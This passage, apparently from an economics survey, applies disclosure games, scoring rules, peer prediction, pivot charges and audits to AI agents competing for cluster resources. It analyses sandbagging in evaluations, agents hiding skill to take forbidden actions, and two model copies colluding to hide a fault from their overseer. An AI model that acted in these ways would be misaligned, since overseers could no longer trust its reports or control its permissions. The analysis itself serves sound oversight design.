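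Full disclosure is still an equilibrium in these games, and the best one for the receiver. It holds if the receiver assumes the worst case that each vague claim allows, but the model doesn't guarantee that agents will settle on it. Titova and Zhang show that if the receiver has only two actions and the range of states is continuous, the sender does as well in its best equilibrium as it could by committing in advance to any disclosure rule.

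### Which senders want to pass for which others

*Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) gives a general condition for full disclosure. A sender's *type* is everything it privately knows. One type wants to pass for another if it would do better when the receiver mistakes it for the other than when the receiver knows the truth. A *worst-case type* in a set is one that no other type in the set wants to pass for. If a message proves only that the sender's type belongs to some set, the receiver can discourage vagueness by assuming that the sender is the worst-case type in that set.

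Full disclosure is then possible if every set of types that a message can prove contains a worst-case type, and if each type has a message of its own proving that it belongs to a set in which it is the worst case. Hagenbach and colleagues show that these conditions are necessary and sufficient when the receiver attributes any unexpected message to a single type. Worst-case types always exist if the senders' wishes to pass for other types never form a circle, as they would if two types each wanted to pass for the other. Without such circles, full disclosure depends only on what the senders can prove.

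On the cluster, a requester with need θ wants to pass for one with a need between θ and θ + 2b. Every requester wants to seem to need more, so these wishes cannot form a circle, and the smallest need in any set is the worst case. Each requester therefore has to prove only that its job needs *at least* a certain amount, without ruling out larger needs.

The result changes if the scheduler doesn't know the direction of the requester's bias. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be +0.12 or −0.12, and records show needs but not biases. A requester that needs 0.50 and wants more would like the scheduler to believe it needs 0.55, while a requester that needs 0.55 and wants less would like the scheduler to believe it needs 0.50. The scheduler can't interpret silence in a way that deters both from staying silent.

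In one equilibrium, the scheduler grants 0.50 when a requester discloses nothing. A requester that wants more hides its need if it is between 0.26 and 0.50, and one that wants less hides its need if it is between 0.50 and 0.74. The scheduler's expected loss is 0.0046, but it would be zero if the scheduler knew the direction of the bias. Not knowing the direction therefore hurts the scheduler when there is hard evidence, although it helped with cheap talk.

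A receiver can sometimes still get full disclosure from senders with unknown aims by refusing to act without evidence. In an example by Hagenbach and colleagues, the receiver chooses policy A, policy B or the status quo, and does not know which policy the sender favours. Full disclosure is possible if every sender likes the status quo even less than the policy it opposes. The receiver must also prefer the status quo to choosing a policy at random, or its refusal would not be credible.

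### Committing to a response in advance

Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Evidence Games*, identify a large class of cases in which a receiver hoping to get more evidence gains nothing by announcing beforehand how it will respond.

In one example, a dean wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth. Half of the professors have no evidence of their worth and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad news and are worth 30. In equilibrium, professors with bad news hide it. Those who show nothing are then worth 50 on average, so the dean pays them 50. To make professors reveal bad news, the dean would have to promise at least as much for it as for silence. But professors with bad news are worth less than those with no evidence, so paying them more than those who show nothing would move salaries further from what people are worth. The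 dean's best promise is to pay 90 for good news and 50 for anything else, as in the equilibrium.

The general result requires that every type of sender always wants a higher reward. It also requires that, for any belief, the receiver has a single best reward and does steadily worse as the reward moves away from it in either direction. A sender must be able to reveal all its evidence and to imitate any type whose evidence is part of its own. Hart and colleagues also assume that telling the whole truth has a slight advantage. Otherwise, there can be equilibria in which nobody shows good news because the receiver suspects that anyone who does is also hiding bad news. Glazer and Rubinstein had already shown, in papers from 2004 and 2006, that a receiver that only accepts or rejects can do as well in some equilibrium as it could by committing to a rule in advance.

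The requester on the cluster falls outside this result because it does not always want more. Take b = 0.12 again, with records that exist half the time, so that a requester that shows no record gets 0.47. A requester that needs 0.30 wants 0.42, so it hides its record. The scheduler could promise 0.37 for a record that shows 0.30. Since 0.37 and 0.47 are equally far from 0.42, the requester is willing to show the record, and the scheduler's error falls from 0.17 to 0.07.

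Similar promises for all needs between 0.23 and 0.35 reduce the scheduler's expected loss from 0.0444 to 0.0427. Even a scheduler that saw every existing record would lose 0.0417, so the promises remove more than half of the loss that hiding records causes. The promises must be binding, because once the scheduler sees the record, it would rather grant 0.30.

### Abilities can be hidden but not faked

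An agent can prove that it can solve a problem by solving it, but it cannot prove that it is unable to. Bergemann and colleagues build this asymmetry into their model of AI agents. A more capable agent can pass every test that a less capable one can, but not the reverse. The same applies to knowledge, since a well-informed agent can pretend to be ignorant.

What a test reveals depends on what the agent wants the receiver to believe. If agents want to look capable, perhaps to win work, unravelling applies. The receiver treats a failed test as a lack of skill, so each agent shows everything it can do. If agents want to look weak, the weak ones cannot prove that they are weak, because stronger agents can copy anything they do. In the terms of Hagenbach and colleagues, a weak agent has no message that proves it belongs to a set in which it is the worst case.

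Suppose skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and every agent wants the receiver's estimate of its skill to be as low as possible. A more skilled agent can copy a less skilled one, so it never gets a higher estimate than the less skilled one. But a rational receiver's estimates cannot fall on average as actual skill rises. The estimate must therefore be 0.50 for every agent, and the receiver learns nothing about skill from the tests.

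AI agents may well have reasons to look weak. Bergemann and colleagues note that AI companies commonly use evaluation results to decide how far to deploy a model, and that researchers have found models deliberately underperforming in evaluations (*sandbagging*). A high score proves ability, but a low score proves inability only if the agent had a reason to do its best. A designer can create that reason by giving wider permissions to agents that demonstrate more skill, but this risks giving the most freedom to agents that are both capable and biased.

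## Rewards that make honest reports the best reply

A requester with a new job has no record to show, and no record can prove what an agent privately believes about the future. The scheduler can still make honesty worthwhile by setting rules in advance for how each report will affect the grant and any charge or reward. Economists call these rules a *mechanism*, which is *incentive compatible* if an honest report is each agent's best choice. The price of 0.24 per unit was a simple example, because it led the requester to ask for exactly what it needed.

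### What the revelation principle promises

Suppose the scheduler charges nothing and promises to grant whatever the requester asks for, up to 0.88 of the cluster. With b = 0.12, the requester asks for its need plus 0.12 or for 0.88, whichever is less. The scheduler could instead ask for the requester's need and promise to grant that need plus 0.12, up to the same cap. The requester then has no reason to exaggerate, and every job gets the same grant as before.

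The *revelation principle* extends this trick to every equilibrium of every mechanism, however complicated the messages. The designer can instead ask each agent for its type, meaning everything it privately knows. The designer then works out which message that type would have sent in the original equilibrium and applies the old rules to that message. If an agent could gain by lying about its type, it could also have gained in the old mechanism by sending another type's message, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism, and it leads to the same outcomes.

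So a designer looking for the best mechanism needs to consider only mechanisms in which reports are honest. But honest reports do not guarantee good outcomes. In the example, every report is true, yet the scheduler grants most jobs too much, and its expected loss is 0.0121. It would rather grant exactly what each job needs, but without payments, if it granted whatever was reported, the requester would add 0.12 to its report. The scheduler must also keep its promise to grant 0.62 after an honest report of 0.50, even though it would then prefer to grant 0.50. And the principle shows only that honesty is one equilibrium, and there may be others.

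Payments widen the range of possible outcomes, but not without limit. Suppose a rule gives outcome a₁ to type 1 and a₂ to type 2, and write U₁ and U₂ for what each type gets from an outcome before payments. If both types prefer honesty, adding their two conditions cancels the payments and leaves

U₁(a₁) + U₂(a₂) ≥ U₁(a₂) + U₂(a₁)

Swapping the outcomes must not raise the total. Granting each job exactly its need passes this test, so a price can keep requesters honest. A rule that grants 0.8 to a job needing 0.2, and 0.2 to a job needing 0.8, fails, so no payments could keep both requesters honest. Bergemann and colleagues extend the test to longer cycles of types and to agents with hidden abilities.

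Without payments, there can be very few rules that make honesty each agent's best choice. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies when agents choose among three or more alternatives and may rank them in any order. If every alternative can win, honesty is always each agent's best choice only under a rule that lets one agent dictate the result.

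### Honesty and obedience

An AI agent usually acts after it reports, perhaps after learning something new. It can also hide its abilities but cannot fake them. Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for such agents. The designer asks for the agent's type and then recommends a plan of action, so incentive compatibility requires the agent both to report its type honestly and to follow the plan.

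These two requirements have to be checked together, because an agent might gain only by breaking both. Suppose an agent that shows skill is given supervised work, which is worth 2 to it, and an agent that shows no skill is given simple unsupervised jobs, which are worth 1. A forbidden job is worth 3 to the agent, but only a skilled agent can do it, and a supervisor would stop it. A skilled agent gains nothing by hiding its skill and then obeying, or by showing its skill and then disobeying. But if it hides its skill and then does the forbidden job, it gets 3 instead of 2.

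The designer can prevent this double deviation by denying every agent that shows no skill the permissions needed for the forbidden job. Agents that really lack the skill lose nothing, because they couldn't have done the job anyway. In the model, such a prohibition counts as a reward of minus infinity.

The principle also requires the ability to imitate other types of agent to be transitive. If a strong agent can pass for a medium one, and a medium one for a weak one, the strong agent must be able to pass for the weak one. Bergemann and colleagues consider this reasonable for tests of ability. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, proves a version of the principle for relationships over many rounds, in which the permissions an agent can expect in later rounds affect what it reports now.

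Even with this principle, asking agents what they know may achieve nothing. In one of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, the designer does not know how capable or how biased an agent is and must decide which actions to permit. If more capable agents are less biased, the designer can offer wider permissions to agents that show more skill, and do as well as if it had known each agent's skill and bias from the start. If more capable agents are more biased, the designer would like to restrict them more tightly, but they would then hide their skill. The designer can do no better than to ignore the agents' reports and give them all the same permissions, which leaves them no reason to lie.

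### Scoring forecasts that events will settle

Suppose the scheduler wants to know how likely a job is to finish by midnight. The requester believes the probability is q and reports r. Let y be 1 if the job finishes in time and 0 if it does not. The scheduler can reward the requester with the *Brier score*, here in a form where higher is better:

S = 1 − (r − y)²

The requester expects y to be 1 with probability q, so its expected score is

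q[1 − (r − 1)²] + (1 − q)(1 − r²) = 1 − q + 2qr − r² = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero exactly when r = q. The honest report is therefore better than any other, which makes the Brier score a *strictly proper scoring rule*. Misstating the probability by d worsens the expected score by d². For example, an agent that believes 0.6 but reports 0.8 worsens its expected score by 0.04.

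A similar-looking reward can fail. If the scheduler paid 1 − |r − y| instead, a requester with a belief of 0.6 would expect 0.4 + 0.2r, so it would report 1. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) gives the quadratic and logarithmic scores as standard examples of strictly proper rules, and notes that they assume an agent that maximises its expected score. A pass mark breaks this assumption. If the requester gets a bonus only for scoring above 0.9, an honest report of 0.6 never earns it, because it scores either 0.84 or 0.64, while a report of 1 earns it with a probability of 60%.

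### When the forecast decides who is selected

The Brier score also fails if the agent cares how the scheduler uses the forecast. Suppose one urgent slot goes to the agent that reports the highest chance of finishing on time. A rival has reported 0.70. The requester believes its own chance is 0.65, and getting the slot is worth B = 0.1 to it. If it reports slightly more than 0.70, it gains 0.1 from the slot and lowers its expected score by only about 0.0025.

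The scheduler might multiply the score by some factor η to make lying more expensive. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, show why this cannot fully solve the problem. If overstating by d is enough to be selected, it pays whenever

B > ηd²

The requester gets the full benefit as soon as it passes its rival, but the loss is proportional to the square of the gap. With a gap of 0.05, η must be at least 40 to deter the lie, and with a gap of 0.01 it must be at least 1,000. For any finite η, some agents will be close enough to the cutoff to gain by exaggerating.

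*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes compensating for the agent's interest in the decision. In this case the scheduler would deduct 0.1 from the reward of whichever agent gets the slot. Getting the slot then brings no net benefit, so the agent's best report depends only on the score. But the scheduler has to know how much the agent benefits from the slot. If the slot is worth 0.12 to the agent, the remaining 0.02 makes overstating worthwhile for gaps of up to 0.14 when η is 1. For an AI agent, part of the benefit may come from outside the cluster, such as a commission its owner earns on completed jobs.

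### Charging agents for what they take from others

With a *pivot charge*, also named after Clarke, the scheduler doesn't need to know each agent's benefit in advance. Agents report how much they value each possible allocation, and the scheduler chooses the one with the highest reported total. Each agent then pays the amount by which its presence reduces the other agents' total reported value.

Suppose the cluster has two slots. Agent A needs both, and they are worth 10 to it. Agents B and C need one slot each, worth 7 to B and 5 to C. If all three report honestly, B and C get the slots, because their combined value of 12 is more than A's 10.

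| Agent | Best total for the others without it | Total for the others with it | Charge | Value minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Without B, the best allocation would give both slots to A, for a total value of 10. With B present, the others get only C's value of 5, so B pays the difference of 5.

B cannot lower its charge by understating its value, because the charge depends only on the other agents' reports and on who gets the slots. If B reports 4, A wins and B loses its gain of 2. A could win both slots by overstating its value as 13, but it would then pay 12 for something worth 10 to it.

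In general, an agent's payoff after the charge equals its true value for the chosen allocation plus the others' reported values, minus a number that its report cannot affect. The scheduler chooses the allocation that maximises the agent's *reported* value plus the others' reported values. If the agent reports honestly, that allocation also maximises its payoff, whatever the others report.

Pivot charges also help with forecasts. Suppose the selected agent receives a credit of 1 if its job finishes on time and pays the rival's report of 0.70. If the requester with a belief of 0.65 exaggerates to win, it expects a credit of 0.65 and pays 0.70, for an expected loss of 0.05 on top of the 0.0025 from the Brier score. The penalty is roughly proportional to the gap between the agent's belief and the rival's report. If the scheduler has underestimated the benefit of selection by 0.02, only agents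 within about 0.02 of the cutoff gain by exaggerating, compared with 0.14 under the score alone. The Brier score is still useful because the charge alone gives an agent no reason to prefer one report over another when both lead to the same selection. Zhou and colleagues' audited scoring rule combines the two and checks only a random sample of outcomes.

These results assume that the scheduler finds the best allocation exactly. If it instead saves time by serving the highest bid first, it gives both slots to A. But if B raises its report from 7 to 11, the scheduler serves B first and gives the remaining slot to C. B pays 5, so exaggerating gains it 2. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) rejects pivot charges for this reason in a setting where advertisers' agents bid over the text a model will produce. Finding the best possible text is too hard, and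 charges based on a text that is good but not the best don't guarantee honesty.

Groups of agents can also manipulate the charge. Suppose B and C are absent, so that A's only rival is an operator with a job that needs both slots and is worth only 2. The operator registers two agents, and each asks for one slot and reports a value of 10. If either agent were removed, the others' best total would be 10, which is also what they get when it takes part. Neither agent therefore pays anything, and the operator takes both slots from A. On a cluster where anyone can start more agents under new names, an operator can do this without an agreement with competitors.

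### Scoring agents against each other

The scheduler can never check some reports, such as whether a job's output was useful or whether an agent saw a warning sign that left no trace. But if several agents have related information, the scheduler can use each agent's report to predict what the others are likely to report, then check that prediction against what they do report.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, built a scoring system on this idea and called it *peer prediction*. Each rater reports only what it observed. The system works out what a rater with that observation should expect another rater to report, then uses a proper scoring rule to score this expectation against the other rater's actual report. An honest report leads the system to the expectation the rater actually holds. If the other rater is honest, that expectation earns the best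 score on average, so honest reporting is an equilibrium.

Bergemann and colleagues give an example with two types, H and L, which we can read as a story about two agents watching the cluster for a fault. Half of the time there is no fault, and both agents are type H, meaning they see nothing wrong. The other half of the time there is a fault, and exactly one agent, equally likely to be either, notices it and is type L. The agents prefer to keep jobs running whether or not there is a fault, but their human overseer wants the jobs to stop if there is one.

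An agent that sees nothing wrong assigns probability 2/3 to the other agent also having seen nothing wrong. An agent that notices the fault is certain that the other has not. The score is twice the probability that an agent of the reported type would assign to the other agent's report, minus the sum of the squares of the probabilities it would assign to each possible report. This is another form of the Brier score.

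| Report | Score if the other reports H | Score if the other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an H agent expects (2/3)(7/9) + (1/3)(1/9) = 5/9 from reporting H, and (2/3)(1) + (1/3)(−1) = 1/3 from reporting L. An L agent gets 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Both types therefore do better by 2/9 when they report honestly, even though nobody checks the hardware.

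This margin must outweigh what an agent gains from a lie. If keeping jobs running is worth 1 to each agent, the one that noticed the fault gains 1 by hiding it, and the designer must multiply all scores by at least 4.5. Bergemann and colleagues also subtract the reported type's own benefit from the action, which removes this temptation, and they forbid every action except the recommended one. Let δ be the smallest squared distance between two types' beliefs about the other agents, and let M be the most that a lie can still gain an agent after the subtraction. They prove that if δ is above zero, multiplying the scores by M/δ is enough to make honesty and obedience an equilibrium for any plan of action the agents can carry out.

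Their model follows an older result about auctions. Cremer and McLean (1988) showed in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* that if bidders have information about each other, a seller can sometimes earn as much as if it knew what each of them was willing to pay. The seller can attach to each bidder's report a bet on what the others report. In the fault example, an agent that reports H might pay 1 if the other reports H and receive 2 if the other reports L. A real H agent expects to break even, while an L agent expects to lose 1. An agent that reports L might pay 3 if the other also reports L and nothing otherwise, which costs a real L agent nothing and an H agent 1 on average. The designer can multiply these bets by any number, and honest agents still break even on average. Such bets exist only if no type's beliefs are an average of the other types'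 beliefs, whereas scoring requires only that the beliefs differ.

The designer must know what each type believes in order to calculate these scores and bets. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) removes this requirement by asking each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 30% of agents report a fault and the average prediction was 20%, reporting a fault earns a high score even though it is a minority view. An agent that has seen a fault has reason to think faults are more common than other agents expect, so it expects its honest answer to score well.

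### Where peer scores can fail

Peer scores work only on agents that respond to them. Zhou and Ackerman found that promising language models an outcome they ranked highly did not improve their writing, which suggests that agents don't automatically respond to such incentives. A score can also serve as a training reward, as in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026). It then changes how a model tends to answer, rather than offering an already trained agent something it wants. An honest equilibrium shows that training could settle on honesty, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

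Bergemann and colleagues assume that rewards are free and can be as large as necessary. This assumption matters most when types have similar beliefs. If one type thinks the other agent will report H with probability 0.50 and another type thinks 0.51, δ is 0.0002, so the designer may have to multiply the scores by 5,000 times M. A large penalty will not deter an operator that can walk away from it. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof by Robert that a seller cannot extract the full value if bidders dislike risk or can lose only a limited amount.

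Agents with different aims may also have identical beliefs. Two copies of a model that have read the same logs will expect the same report from a third agent, even if one copy's owner wants 0.12 more than the job needs and the other's wants 0.30 more, so peer scores cannot distinguish between them. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, found that this problem is hard to dismiss as a special case. Suppose the priors the designer considers possible include all mixtures of those priors. If agents' beliefs fail to determine their preferences under even one of these priors, full extraction is impossible under most of them.

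Collusion is a danger even in the fault example. An honest agent's average score, before it knows its type, is 2/3. If both agents always report H, each scores 7/9, and the human never hears of a fault. This is not an equilibrium, because either agent could get 1 by switching to L. But two copies of one model might not switch, since each can expect the other to make the same choice. Bergemann and colleagues leave collusion to future work.

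Other equilibria produce uninformative reports without any collusion. If one agent always reports L and the other always reports H, neither gains by changing its report, whatever it has seen. The first scores 1 every time and the second scores 1/9. Alternatively, both agents can ignore what they see and report a fault at random with probability 1/6. Each then expects a score of 2/3 from either report, the same as under honest reporting. If looking for faults takes any effort, both agents prefer this equilibrium to the honest one.

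Qiu and colleagues use a different score that can make honesty more attractive. It rewards an answer for how much it improves the prediction of another agent's answer, so an uninformative answer gets no reward. They prove that if all participants share the same prior, no equilibrium gives an agent a higher average reward than the honest one. If priors differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium in a large enough pool, but the proof requires the members' priors to be drawn independently from one population. A pool of copies of one model has far fewer independent priors than members.

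Bergemann and colleagues also describe a case in which the desired equilibrium is the only one. Suppose two agents each set the allocation for their own half of the cluster, and both know what the jobs need. One wants to allocate b more than the jobs need, and the other wants to allocate b less. The designer, who does not know b, penalises each agent by 4.5 times the squared difference between the two allocations. Each agent then chooses an allocation that differs from the true need by only a tenth of b, and a larger penalty reduces that difference further. This works because the agents' biases are opposite; if both wanted more than the jobs need, they could avoid the penalty by agreeing on too much.

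### Preferences that depend on the prompt

Pivot charges assume that each agent has definite values to report, but a language model may value the same slot differently under different prompts. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) argues that pivot charges fail for this reason. Suppose a model prefers allocation a under its current prompt and a′ under another. Guo claims that, when the other agents have certain values, the model gains by reporting the values it would have under the other prompt.

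The payment in the proof has the wrong sign. Guo defines the charge as the others' total with the agent present minus their best total without it. This number is never positive, so agents receive money for the harm they cause. Under this rule, agent A in the slot example could report 13, take both slots and collect 12 for displacing B and C. It would gain from this lie even if its preferences never changed.

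With the correct charge, the gain from the lie that Guo describes is

[v(a′) + others' total at a′] − [v(a) + others' total at a]

where v is the agent's value under its current prompt. This cannot be positive, because a is the allocation that the scheduler chooses when the agent reports v honestly, and it chooses the one with the highest total. An agent that might have had other values under another prompt is simply an agent with several possible types, which pivot charges already allow for.

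Prompt dependence still causes a practical problem, because an agent may honestly report values that differ from its owner's. Suppose the two slots are worth 10 to A's owner, but a careless prompt leads A to act as if they were worth 13. A honestly reports 13, wins and pays 12. Its owner loses 2, and the slots go to a less valuable use. Anyone who can insert text into A's prompt can cause the same harm on purpose. The mechanism cannot detect this, because it relies on the owner to give the agent the right aims. Bergemann and colleagues therefore suggest reading their results as conditional on the prompt. If the prompt changes after an agent has reported honestly, the agent may no longer be obedient under the new prompt.

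Guo's proposed remedy is useful for a different reason, which is that agents can easily see why honesty is their best choice. In an *obviously strategy-proof* mechanism, the worst possible outcome of an honest choice is at least as good for the agent as the best possible outcome of a dishonest one. An agent offered a slot at a posted price only has to compare the price with its own value, while the logic of a pivot charge takes several steps to follow. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* found that truthfulness varied between models even under rules that make it the best choice. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports similar differences and suggests that the rule descriptions may have been too complex for the agents. A posted price would help such agents, but an agent whose prompt overstates the value of a slot will still pay too much for it.

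## What it costs to enforce truthful reports

Bergemann and colleagues can treat the rewards that keep agents honest as free because a developer training its own model gives rewards that are only numbers. When agents have separate owners, the rewards are money, computing time or permissions, and one side gives up what the other receives.

Suppose the scheduler wants to buy back a slot from an agent whose cost of giving it up is either 0.2 or 0.5. If the scheduler pays whatever cost the agent reports, an agent with a cost of 0.2 will report 0.5. To get truthful reports and always buy the slot, the scheduler has to pay 0.5 whatever the agent reports, so the low-cost agent receives 0.3 more than its cost. This excess is an *information rent*. The scheduler can avoid it by never paying more than 0.2, but then it can't buy the slot when the cost is 0.5.

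### Trade between two agents

When both sides have private information, the rents can exceed the total gain from trade. Suppose one agent holds a slot worth s to the agent's owner, and another agent's owner values the slot at v. Each agent knows only its own owner's value, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The slot should change hands whenever v is greater than s. If it always does, the average gain is 1/6, counting meetings without a trade as zero.

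A seller with cost s can imitate one whose cost is slightly higher, s + ε. It would receive the same payments but give up ε less whenever it sold. An honest seller must therefore earn more than that higher-cost seller, by at least ε times the chance of a sale. Adding up these steps gives the formula that Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, derived for the seller's expected profit:

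U(s) = U(1) + ∫ₛ¹ p(t) dt

Here p(t) is the chance that a seller with cost t sells. If the slot always goes to the agent that values it more, p(t) is 1 − t, the seller's rent is (1 − s)²/2, and the buyer's rent is v²/2. Each rent averages 1/6, so together they average 1/3, twice the average value the trades create.

Under pivot charges, the buyer pays s, the value the seller gives up, and the seller receives v, the value the buyer gains. An outsider has to cover the shortfall of v − s on every trade, which averages 1/6 per meeting. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller subsidy is enough if both agents may refuse to take part. The subsidy also gives the agents a reason to collude. If the seller reports 0 and the buyer reports 1, the buyer pays nothing, the seller receives 1, and their owners can split the money.

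Without a subsidy, the gains from trade must cover the rents. Allowing a trade between agents with figures s and v creates a gain of v − s but adds s + (1 − v) to the expected rents. The gains therefore cover the rents only if v exceeds s by at least 1/2 on average across the trades that take place. If every worthwhile trade goes ahead, the average gap is only 1/3. Giving up the trades with the smallest gaps raises this average with the least loss of gains, and the best rule allows a trade only when v exceeds s by at least 1/4.

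This rule yields an expected gain from trade of 9/64, or 84% of the possible 1/6. It blocks 44% of the worthwhile trades, but those are the ones with the smallest gains.

A simple game reaches this limit without requiring honest reports. Each agent names a price, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which a seller with cost s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. A seller with a cost of 0.3 asks for 0.45, and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers 0.48, so they trade at about 0.47. If the buyer's value were 0.5, it would offer 0.42 and they would not trade, although both could have gained. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other bargaining procedure has an equilibrium with a higher total gain, as long as each agent can walk away, so better negotiators might divide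 the gains differently but could not recover the lost trades.

A posted price of 1/2 comes close. The agents trade if the seller's cost is below 1/2 and the buyer's value is above 1/2, which gives an average gain of 1/8, or 75% of the possible gain. Language-model agents can struggle with more complicated rules, so the simplicity may be worth losing a further 9% of the possible gain.

The impossibility result depends on costs and values varying over a continuous range. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. But if there is even a small probability that the cost falls anywhere between 1 and 4 and the value anywhere between 0 and 3, some worthwhile trades will be lost without a subsidy.

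The result also depends on when the agents can refuse to take part. Mechanisms by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet achieve every worthwhile trade without a subsidy, but some agents expect to lose by taking part. If the two sides share the average gain equally, each expects to gain 1/12 before it learns its own cost or value. Once a seller learns its cost s, its expected profit is (1 − s)²/2 − 1/12, which is negative when s is above about 0.59. Owners could therefore get every worthwhile trade without a subsidy by binding their agents to the rules before either side knows what a particular slot is worth, while both still expect to gain.

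### Audits, fines and agents with nothing to lose

If the scheduler can check a report against the facts, it can use a fine instead of a rent. Suppose a lie gains the agent g, and the scheduler checks a share q of reports at random. A check always reveals the truth. If the scheduler catches a lie, it undoes the gain and takes a fine F. Lying does not pay when

(1 − q)g ≤ qF

q ≥ g/(g + F)

If an agent can gain 100 by lying and has deposited a bond of 500, the scheduler must check at least one report in six. A larger bond reduces the number of checks needed, and honest agents never lose it. The table gives the minimum checking rates for a gain of 100, including cases where the damage is permanent and a caught liar keeps what it gained.

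| Most a caught liar can forfeit | Share of reports to check if the lie can be undone | Share to check if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 1% | 1% |
| 500 | 17% | 20% |
| 100 | 50% | 100% |
| 50 | 67% | no rate is enough |
| 0 | 100% | no rate is enough |

A fixed bond also deters lying less as the stakes rise. If a lie gains 10,000 and the bond stays at 500, the scheduler must check 95% of reports. The required rate also rises if checks miss some lies. If checks catch only half of lies, the rate doubles from one in six to one in three, and if they catch fewer than a sixth, even checking every report would not deter lying. Detectors that read a model's internals could make checking easier, but any lies they miss would raise the required rate in the same way.

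An AI agent has no assets of its own, so any bond has to come from its owner or operator. Without one, the scheduler can offer a bonus for passing a check, which a liar forfeits. At a rate of one check in six, the bonus has to be 500 to outweigh a gain of 100, and the scheduler pays 83 per report on average. More generally, if each check costs k, an honest report costs the scheduler

(1 − q)g + qk

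If k is less than g, the scheduler does best to check every report and pay no bonus. If k is more than g, it does best to check rarely and offer very large bonuses, and its cost per report approaches g. An honest report from an agent with nothing to lose therefore costs at least the smaller of g and k. The scheduler should do without any report that is worth less to it than that.

Some agreements need fewer audits because their payments depend less on the report. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies two parties who share a risky income that one of them can see and the other can learn only through a costly audit. When there is no audit, the payment must be a fixed amount, because otherwise the informed party would report whichever income led to the lowest payment. If audits are predictable, the best contract is a fixed payment,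 with an audit and a lower payment when the income is low. Townsend used this result to explain why firms borrow through bonds and why insurance policies have deductibles.

Suppose an operator funds an agent's online shop, whose income is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the agent owes 64% of its income, the operator receives 0.32 on average but has to audit every report. If the agent instead owes a fixed 0.40, and hands over everything when it earns less, the operator receives the same average but audits only the 40% of cases in which the agent says it cannot pay in full. Townsend found that random audits can improve on this arrangement.

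### Giving a slot to the agent with the best claim

Checks can also replace money when several agents compete for one slot. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) assumes that every agent wants the slot and that the decision maker cannot charge them but can, at a cost, learn an agent's true value before awarding it. Under the best rule, the decision maker names one favoured agent in advance. If no other agent claims a value above a threshold, the favoured agent receives the slot unchecked. Otherwise, the decision maker checks the agent with the highest claim and awards it the slot if the claim is true.

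No agent can gain by exaggerating under this rule. The favoured agent wins without a check when all the others report low values, whatever it reports itself. In every other case, any agent, including the favoured one, must pass a check to win. The rule needs no fine, because an agent caught lying does not get the slot.

If each agent's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and a check costs k, the threshold for claims is √(2k). With k = 0.08, the threshold is 0.40, and a decision maker with two agents gets 0.608 on average after paying for checks. It would get 0.50 from a random award, 0.587 from checking every winner, and 0.667 with full information. The shortfall from full information comes partly from the cost of checks and partly from giving the slot to the favoured agent when the other had a somewhat better use for it.

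The outcome is much worse if the decision maker learns the truth only after the agent has used the slot. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies a decision maker who learns the winner's true value at no cost but can take back only part of what the winner gained. If the highest claim wins, an agent with a low value has almost no chance of winning honestly, so it exaggerates to get a fair chance of keeping part of the prize. Every agent therefore claims the maximum, and the award is in effect a lottery.

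The decision maker has to let such agents win fairly often to keep them honest. If it can take back half of the benefit, an agent with the lowest value must be at least half as likely to win as one with the highest. The slots that go to low-value agents are an information rent, which is what the decision maker gives up to get truthful reports. When there are many agents, the best rule shortlists everyone whose value is above a threshold and a random share of the rest, then draws a winner from the list.

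If values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the best threshold and the winner's average value are both 0.586, whether there are two agents or ten. With full information, the best of ten agents would have an average value of 0.909. A scheduler that can recover only half of a liar's gain therefore cannot compensate for that limit by inviting more applicants.

### Permissions that depend on ability

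In the sandbagging example by Bergemann and colleagues, the designer gives up some use of what it learns in order to get honesty. An agent shows its skill in a test, and the designer then caps the actions the agent may take. A more skilled agent can take higher actions. The states and payoffs are the same as in the cluster example, with the designer in place of the scheduler.

If the designer knows b and b is at most 1/2, the best cap is 1 − b. When the cap, a, binds, it is too low for states above it, which cover a range of 1 − a, and too high for some states below it, which cover a range of b. The designer does best when these ranges are equal, so a more biased agent should have a tighter cap.

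But if a lower score brought a higher cap, skilled agents would score lower on purpose. So test results can be truthful only if the cap never falls as the score rises.

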